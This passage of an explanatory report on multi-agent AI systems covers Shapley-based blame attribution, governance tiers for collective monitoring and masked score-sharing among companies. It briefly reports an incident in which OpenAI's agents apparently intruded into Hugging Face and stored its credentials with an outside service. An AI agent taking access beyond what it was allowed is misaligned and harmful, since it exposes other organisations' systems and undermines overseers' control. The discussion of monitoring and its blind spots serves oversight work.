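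A Shapley share measures how much the risk depended on an agent's action, not whether the agent did anything wrong. If the shared account has a limit of 100, and agent A pays out 90 and agent B pays out 30, together they overdraw it by 20, though neither payment would do so alone. Each agent's share of the overdraft is 10, although A spent three times as much. If the investigators measure total spending instead, the shares are 90 and 30. The shares therefore depend on what the investigators choose to measure, and neither set shows which payment the company needed more.

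The method can even assign the whole share to an agent that followed its instructions. In the supply-chain example, the purchasing agent ordered materials to match the forecasting agent's misread number. Tang and colleagues' re-runs repeat every uncorrected action exactly. If they corrected only the forecast, the company would still buy far too much, whereas correcting the order would keep the wrong forecast from doing any harm. The purchasing agent would therefore get the whole share for the surplus, and the forecasting agent, which made the only mistake, would get none.

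The result may still help responders, because cancelling the order is the quickest way to prevent the loss. To prevent the next error, they have to trace the number back to the chart, and a record of which agent used which other agent's output is more useful for this than a list of shares.

All of this requires a system that investigators can run again with different actions. A company can do that with a simulation, and perhaps with a test copy of its own agents. It can't re-run an afternoon of interactions with real customers, or replace the actions of another company's agents.

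### When no one can see every agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents have. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The framework warns that some failures arise between agents where "no single organisation's controls can reach".

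These tiers largely determine who could run a collective alert. A single organisation can collect every agent's score, set the threshold and stop any agent. In a federation, the operator of the shared platform may see every transaction but not the agents' reasoning or internal scores, unless the rules require members to share them. The operator also needs authority to act on an alert, since no member can stop another's agents. In an open environment, perhaps no one can even list the agents, let alone compile a baseline for them.

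The Hugging Face incident shows how evidence can be split between two organisations. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A few matching identifiers were enough to link the two investigations on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account.

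Exchanging identifiers after an attack reveals much less than continuously pooling records. A shared pool could contain customers' messages, prices, contracts and the reasoning of each company's agents. Competitors could learn from it, and an intruder would need to break into only one place. Pooling can also create the danger described earlier, where harmless pieces of data reveal something sensitive when combined.

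Companies can reduce this cost by sharing risk scores instead of the records behind them. If the combined measure is a sum, they don't even have to reveal their scores. Suppose three companies have scores of 4, 6 and 5. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one company adds to its score and the other subtracts. If the first and second companies agree on 7, the second and third on 3, and the first and third on 2, they publish:

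- first company: 4 + 7 + 2 = 13
- second company: 6 − 7 + 3 = 2
- third company: 5 − 3 − 2 = 0

The published numbers add up to 15, the same as the real scores, because the random numbers cancel. None of the companies has disclosed its own score. The protection fails if two of them share their scores with each other, since they can subtract those from the total to get the third company's. The companies also have to agree on a common scale and trust each other to report honestly.

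Like any sum, the total can miss mismatches between agents and doesn't show how errors spread. Hiding the scores also makes an alert harder to trace, because each company can check its own agents but nobody can tell which company to ask first. The companies could agree in advance to disclose their scores, and then selected records, only after an alert. This resembles Sharfman and colleagues' scheme, in which computers exchange data only after one of them breaks a local limit. It would keep records private on most days, but every false alarm would expose some of them, so the companies would also have to consider lost privacy when they set the threshold.
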